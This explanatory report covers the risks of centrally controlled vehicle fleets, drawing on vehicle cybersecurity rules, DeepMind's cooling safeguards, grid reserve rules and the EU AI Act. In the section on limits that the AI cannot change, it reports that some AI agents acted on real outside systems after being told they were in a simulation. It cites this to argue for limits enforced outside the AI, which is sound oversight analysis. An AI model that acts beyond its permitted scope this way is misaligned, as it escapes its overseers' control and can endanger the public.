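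A failure alone is poor evidence of intent. In late November 2025, Porsches in Russia began to lock themselves when their factory tracking system lost its connection. A representative of the dealer group Rolf suggested that this might be deliberate, but no evidence supports the claim, according to Security Affairs' *Porsche outage in Russia serves as a reminder of the risks*. A server fault or an expired subscription would have looked the same to drivers as sabotage, though the war made sabotage easy to believe. Only records of the commands sent to the cars could settle the question, and the manufacturer or its supplier would normally hold those.

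Ruter chose to limit the access. It began installing firewalls to keep control of the buses local, planned stricter security requirements for future purchases, and met with the Ministry of Transport to discuss national rules. In Denmark, the public transport company Movia, which had more than 200 Yutong buses, started looking for ways to close the same security gap. Danish civil-protection officials said they knew of no case in which anyone had disabled a bus remotely.

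With these firewalls, both the manufacturer and Ruter must approve every update. Ruter needs staff who can judge what an update does, and the buses run without the latest security fixes while those staff review it. An operator can't read through millions of lines of a manufacturer's code, but it can stage the release itself, installing the update on two or three buses and driving them for a few days before releasing it to the others.

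### The United Nations rules on cybersecurity and updates

Two United Nations regulations, both in force since January 2021, deal with these risks. The European Union, whose vehicle rules Norway also follows, has applied them to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. They cover buses as well as cars. The United States does not apply them, so they did not protect American Jeep owners.

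Under Regulation No. 155, an authority inspects the manufacturer's system for managing cybersecurity and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must consider a list of threats that includes stolen signing keys, tampered updates and dishonest staff. It must be able to detect attacks on its vehicles and keep data for investigating them. It must also report to the authority at least once a year.

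Regulation No. 156 does the same for updates. The manufacturer must document each update's purpose, the systems it affects, how it was tested and which vehicles will receive it, and must keep a register of software versions that an authority can audit. If an update affects something the authority approved when it first approved the vehicle type, such as the brakes, the authority must also approve the change. Other updates need no outside approval.

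The manufacturer must also tell the vehicle's user about an update before installing it, but does not need the user's consent. A fleet manager's staff count as users, so an operator like Ruter must be told about an update but has no right to refuse it. Jeep's silent repair would have been hard to reconcile even with the duty to inform.

The regulation requires that a vehicle be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state after a "failed or interrupted" update. This covers a file that arrives damaged, but it probably does not cover Jeep's case, because that update installed successfully and the fault was in the software itself. The manufacturer would argue that the text concerns installation, which is the better reading, though a regulator could argue that an update that stops the car has failed in the ordinary sense.

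Both regulations make the manufacturer responsible for protecting the vehicle, so they do little to help an operator that distrusts the manufacturer. Yutong could hold valid certificates under both and still have all the access that Ruter found.

### The American rule on Chinese and Russian software

The US Commerce Department bases its approach on distrust of certain manufacturers. Its rule on connected vehicles, published in January 2025 and in effect since 17 March 2025, prohibits the import or sale of cars whose communication or automated driving software has a sufficient link to China or Russia. Under the published timetable, the software ban begins with model year 2027 cars, which reach American showrooms in 2026. A ban on communication hardware follows with model year 2030. Companies under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected cars in the United States from model year 2027,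 even if the software comes from elsewhere.

The rule exempts software developed before 17 March 2026, provided that no company with such a link maintains or alters it after that date. The condition is needed because whoever maintains software controls it. A carmaker may keep old code written in Shanghai but may not let the Shanghai team update it.

Manufacturers must declare each year that they comply, and keep supporting records of where the software came from for ten years. The rule does not require them to log updates, test them before release or be able to roll them back. FCA US could have complied fully and still sent the faulty update of October 2025. The rule also covers only vehicles of up to about 4.5 tonnes, so it would not apply to a Yutong city bus.

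The argument for a ban by country of origin is that no inspection can find every hidden function in a large program, and a government can pressure a company under its jurisdiction at any time. This argument is strong for automated driving software, because an operator cannot isolate it the way Ruter isolated its buses. But a ban deprives buyers of cheaper vehicles, and it can create false confidence, because an intruder who steals an American company's signing key gets the same control a disloyal supplier would have had.

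| | Logs | Approval | Rollback | Limit on vehicles changed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Data for investigating attacks, and a report at least yearly | Certificate for the manufacturer's cybersecurity system, and approval of the vehicle type | No specific duty | None |
| UN Regulation 156 | Purpose, testing and target vehicles of each update | Certificate for the update system, and new approval only if an update affects an approved feature | Previous version or safe state after a failed or interrupted update | None |
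| US Commerce Department rule | Ten years of records on the software's origin | Yearly declaration by the manufacturer | None | None |

None of the three rules therefore prevents a manufacturer from updating all its connected vehicles in one night. Regulation 156 comes closest, since the manufacturer has to document which vehicles an update is for, and an inspector could use that record to see how many it intended to update together. A cap would be simple to add, for example no more than 5% of the vehicles in a city on the first day. It would need an exception for repairs as urgent as Volvo's, and the manufacturer should have to record who used the exception and why.

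## Automated control of cooling plants, power grids and road traffic

People decided to send Jeep's faulty update, as they do when ordering a fleet away from a fire. An automated system can also issue such commands to many machines at once, every few minutes, without anyone approving each one. By 2018, Google was letting an AI control the cooling of several data centres this way.

### An AI takes over the cooling

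Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to remove. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for this equipment, and operators applied them by hand. According to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the operators learned some useful habits from the system but found the work too laborious, and asked whether it could make the changes itself.

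The newer system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system picks the one that would use the least energy within its safety limits. The data centre's own control system checks these settings before applying them. The newer system therefore issues up to 288 sets of instructions a day, far more than a person could review carefully.

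Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The last column of the table suggests what each might mean for a robotaxi fleet.

| Safeguard | In the cooling plant | In a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Checks that the AI stays within the safety limits | Counts the vehicles on each street and compares the total with a limit |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant in a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit | Stops new orders and lets vehicles finish their trips |
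| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes when control passes from the AI | Switches vehicles over in small groups |
| Two-layer verification | Checks settings against the operators' limits, then against the site's own | Checks an order at the control centre, then again in each vehicle |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud system in touch with the plant | Tracks which vehicles received the order |
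| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions in which the AI has low confidence | Discards orders based on a doubtful traffic forecast |
| Rules as backup | Returns the plant to ordinary automatic controls | Returns dispatch to simple, fixed rules |
| Human override | Lets an operator overrule the AI at any time | Lets a supervisor cancel any order |

Uncertainty estimation is the weakest of these safeguards because it relies on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which can be low even when the model is wrong. Google also limited the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability.

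When the AI first took control, the plants used 12% less energy than before for the same amount of cooling. Nine months later, the saving was around 30%. These savings apply only to cooling, so if cooling used a tenth of a site's electricity, the site's total use would fall by about 3%. Gamble and Gao do not say how often the plants fell back to ordinary controls or an operator stepped in. That information would be more useful for judging safety than the energy figures are.

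Later trials have found smaller savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 study that saved 14–21% in a working data centre with a method that learns from past records instead of experimenting on the live plant. It also notes that critics faulted Google's 2016 claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy because others could not review or reproduce it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments.

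DeepMind and Google also tested AI control in two commercial buildings with the building-management company Trane, and saved about 9% and 13%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two kinds of safety limit that the engineers separated in these tests. Software can guarantee a limit on its commands, such as the highest setting it may choose for a pump. A limit on the result, such as the temperature an hour later, depends on a forecast that may be wrong. Similarly, a fleet operator can guarantee that it will send no more than 50 vehicles to a street, but it can only predict how long the queue there will be.

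### Keeping enough reserve for the largest loss

Power grids have used automatic control for much longer. Supply and demand have to match from second to second, and when a large power station fails, the frequency of the whole grid starts to fall below its normal value (50 hertz in Europe). If it falls too far, more equipment disconnects and the failure can spread.

Grid operators cannot know which power station will fail next, so they usually keep enough reserve to survive the loss of the largest single source. ENTSO-E (2012), the association of European grid operators, explains that the reserve has to keep the frequency within its permitted range after a "reference incident". On very large grids, that incident is the loss of the two biggest units together. For continental Europe, it is a loss of 3,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

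The continental operators have since refined the rule. *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025) sets out a calculation that starts with a reserve of 3,000 MW and simulates at least 200 years of operation, minute by minute, with random power-station failures and other disturbances. If the reserve is insufficient more than once in 20 years, the operators add 100 MW and run the simulation again. They repeat the calculation every two years. According to ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*, this method became part of the grid operators' common agreement in December 2025.

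The reserve's fastest layer typically acts within 30 seconds to stop the frequency from falling further. Slower reserves then bring the frequency back to normal, with a target of 15 minutes, which frees the fast layer for the next failure. Each operator contributes a share. The shares listed in ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) add up to 3,157 MW, including 516 MW from France. The continental grid's frequency was outside its standard range for 13,922 minutes in 2025, within the annual target of 15,000.

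The rule covers only a shortage or surplus of power. It did not prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, because that failure spread through excessive voltage, which spare generating power does not correct.

### A cap on how many vehicles one order may move

The equivalent rule for vehicles is that no single order may move more of them than the streets and the recovery crews can absorb. Suppose the streets leading out of an area have room for *c* extra vehicles a minute, and the vehicles must leave within *T* minutes. The streets can then take *cT* vehicles. Suppose also that a share *f* of the vehicles gets stuck, that *k* crews each need *t* minutes to remove one, and that the city will tolerate blocked lanes for at most *H* minutes. The cap is the smaller of

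*cT* and *kH* / (*ft*)

In an invented example, 20 vehicles a minute enter the streets for 15 minutes, 300 in total. Ten crews have an hour to clear them all, but each crew needs 30 minutes per vehicle, so together they can remove only 20.

| Share of vehicles that gets stuck | Limit set by the streets | Limit set by the crews | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| 20% | 300 | 100 | 100 |
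| All | 300 | 20 | 20 |

A grid operator would choose the last row, because grid rules assume that the largest source fails completely. The Wuhan stoppage suggests that this assumption is not too pessimistic for vehicles.

Under a cap of 20, the operator could still reroute a fleet of hundreds by sending the vehicles in waves. It could send 20 every two minutes and halt the order if a wave gets stuck. Without a halt, the last of 300 vehicles would set off 28 minutes after the first, nearly twice as long as the streets alone would require. During a wildfire, such a delay could be more dangerous than a traffic jam, so the operator should be able to exceed the cap for vehicles with passengers in the path of the fire.

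Waves help only if the order itself causes the trouble and the trouble appears before the next wave leaves. A failed server would stop all 300 vehicles whether or not they had received the order. A cap on orders can therefore supplement, but not replace, dividing the fleet into independent groups.

Cities could not yet copy the grid's 20-year calculation. Grid operators have long records of power-station failures, while robotaxi companies have had only a handful of mass stoppages and have published little about them. A city could start with a fixed number for each district, as the continental grid did with its 3,000 MW, and adjust it as evidence accumulates. It could immediately adopt the European requirement that operators justify every threshold to their regulators before each calculation.

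### Many small devices, one controller

The largest source on a grid may be thousands of rooftop solar installations that one company can control remotely. Every installation has an inverter, which converts the panels' output into the kind of current the grid uses, and the manufacturer can often reach it over the internet. Euronews (2025) reported that more than a dozen manufacturers control well over 3,000 MW of solar capacity, apparently each. Shutting down the panels one company controls could therefore cause as large a loss as the whole continental reserve is meant to cover.

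The figure comes from *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the industry association SolarPower Europe. The report recommends allowing control of such combined devices only from places with security equivalent to the EU's. A forum of European inverter makers gave technical advice on the report. Those companies could benefit from restrictions on their foreign rivals, though their interest does not change the risk itself.

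Lithuania began restricting remote control of inverters in May 2025 and extended the rules to existing installations a year later, according to *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) by the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency. The EU has new limits on funding for projects with inverters from China and other "high-risk" countries, but the IEA expects them to miss most small rooftop installations, which matter only in large numbers.

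Britain plans to regulate companies according to how much electrical load they can switch at once. *Large Load Controllers* (2026), a consultation from Britain's energy department, DESNZ, sets the threshold at 300 MW of smart appliances, such as car chargers and batteries. About 43,000 home chargers of 7 kW each would reach it. Companies that meet the threshold would have to manage their cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. The department expects the law to take effect around autumn 2027 and proposes giving companies until the end of 2029 to comply fully.

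A similar threshold would suit robotaxis, because it depends on how many vehicles a company can command rather than how many it owns. But the British plan has a serious gap, because it leaves out manufacturers that only send software updates to appliances. Jeep's update stopped cars without anyone ordering them to stop, and a bad update could switch off chargers in the same way.

Britain already requires a simpler protection inside the charger. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), a charger normally waits a random time of up to ten minutes before it starts charging or changes its rate. If 43,000 chargers are all set to start at 11 p.m., their demand rises by about 30 MW a minute instead of jumping by 300 MW at once. The owner can cancel the delay.

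Robotaxis could treat non-urgent diversions in the same way. If a street has room for ten extra vehicles a minute, 300 vehicles would need a random delay of up to half an hour. Because each vehicle would choose its own delay, the protection would still work if the dispatch service failed to stagger the order. A fleet should avoid one weakness of the British rule, which requires the maximum delay to be adjustable over the network. An intruder with access to that setting might be able to reduce it to zero.

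### AI in traffic lights and dispatch

In road traffic, AI has already moved from advice to direct control, as it did in Google's cooling project. Google's Green Light project uses traffic data from Google Maps to suggest new timings for traffic lights, and city engineers decide whether to adopt them. In 2023 Google reported early results of up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at junctions. These are the best cases, so the average improvement is presumably smaller.

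Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, controls traffic lights directly. A computer at each junction plans its own timings from the traffic it detects, then sends neighbouring junctions an estimate of how many cars are coming. In a trial at nine junctions in Pittsburgh in 2012, travel times fell by about 25%. Surtrac has no central computer that could send a bad order to the whole city, but a fault in the shared software could still affect every junction.

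Ride-hailing companies also use learning systems to match riders with drivers. In 2023, Lyft's researchers reported that theirs was bringing in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Lyft's drivers could turn down a bad match, but a robotaxi goes wherever the dispatch service sends it. A city can also learn little about safety from revenue and travel time. It would need to know how often the system sent too many cars to one place.

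### The AI Act's rules for road traffic

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI. This category includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, because its failure could endanger lives and cause widespread disruption, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

A high-risk system must automatically log events throughout its life, and whoever uses it must keep the logs for at least six months. It must also allow human oversight, so that a trained person can understand its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days before that date the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports.

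The term "safety component" may exclude much of the AI that controls traffic. The Act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or the infrastructure, but that the infrastructure can function without. AI that detects a tunnel fire and closes the entrance fits this description well, but AI that times traffic lights to shorten queues fits it less well. A private company's dispatch service may not even count as managing road traffic. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a section on road traffic that should influence how regulators classify these systems.

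The software that drives the vehicle falls largely under laws other than the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in motor vehicles and certain other products that already have their own EU safety rules. A robotaxi's dispatch service could therefore fall outside both the Act and the vehicle safety rules. Probably neither would require the service to log an order sending 300 vehicles to the same bridge.

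Closing that gap would be worthwhile, since a continuous log would also cover the ordinary dispatch orders that German law probably leaves unrecorded. Human oversight would be harder to apply, because a person can't examine every dispatch decision for a thousand vehicles, and San Francisco's blackout showed what happens when too many vehicles wait for human approval. Google's data centres have a more realistic arrangement, in which operators set the limits in advance and step in when something looks wrong. A fleet supervisor would also need other options besides a stop button, since stopping every vehicle could be the most dangerous order available.

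### Limits that the AI cannot change

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that some of its AI agents had acted on real outside systems after being told in their instructions that they were in a simulation. The company believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented these incidents.

This is a reason to enforce limits outside the AI. An instruction such as "never send more than 50 vehicles to one street" works only if the AI interprets both the instruction and its situation correctly. Enforcing the limit on a separate computer already helps protect against intruders. It would also block the fifty-first vehicle if the AI had wrongly concluded that the street was part of an exercise. The AI must not be able to log in to that computer or update its software.

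Traffic lights in the United States have long had a protection like this. The cabinet at a junction contains a monitor, separate from the controller that times the lights. If conflicting directions get a green light together, the monitor overrides the controller and sets the lights flashing. An AI can therefore cause long queues with poor timings, but it cannot make traffic collide by giving conflicting directions a green light.

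Some experimental evidence also supports outside limits. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes a study of a cooling AI that first learned by imitation and then had its unsafe settings corrected before they took effect. This AI broke temperature limits far less often than AI that had only learned to avoid penalties. The study combined two changes, so the correction may not account for all of the improvement.

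An outside limit can still fail if it relies on the same information as the AI. If a broken sensor reports an empty street, the AI will send vehicles there and the second computer will let them through. The limit should have its own source of data, such as the vehicles' reported speeds or the city's cameras. The limit also blocks only the dangers that somebody anticipated. A cap on every street would not prevent an AI from sending a permitted number of vehicles down each of the six streets around a hospital, unless someone had also capped the district as a whole.

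Strict limits reduce performance, as Google accepted when it kept its AI to a narrow range of settings. For a fleet, they mean longer waits and more empty driving. An operator could reasonably widen the limits after months without trouble, but a person should make and record that decision.

### Where the comparisons fail

When a power station fails, a station hundreds of kilometres away can make up the loss. But an empty street across town doesn't help cars stuck at a bridge, and no city keeps spare roads closed until it needs them. A city's closest equivalent to a reserve is unused room on its streets, along with empty parking spaces and recovery crews on standby. The crews and parking spaces cost money. Grid operators recover the cost of their reserves through electricity bills. A city could make each robotaxi company pay for a share of the crews and spaces in proportion to its fleet, much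 as each grid operator contributes a share of the 3,000 MW reserve.

Grid reserves can also respond without waiting for an order, because frequency falls across the whole grid when supply is short, and every power station can measure the drop. Roads have no signal that reaches everyone. A robotaxi can detect that the street ahead is full and stay out of the junction, but it can't detect from there that the next three streets are full too.

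A data centre also usually takes minutes to become dangerously hot, which leaves time to return to the ordinary controls. A car on a fast road may have only a few seconds and, unlike Poland's trains, is not safe once it has stopped.

The greatest difference from power grids is that cars carry people. Megawatts are interchangeable, and in a severe shortage grid operators cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. A cap that only counts vehicles doesn't account for how urgent each passenger's trip is or how often that passenger has already taken the longer route.

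The operator can, however, move empty vehicles first. Robotaxis drive empty much of the time, so on an average day the operator could divert or park many of them without delaying passengers. These vehicles are the closest thing a fleet has to a reserve, but there will be fewer of them at rush hour or during an evacuation, when the streets have the least spare room.
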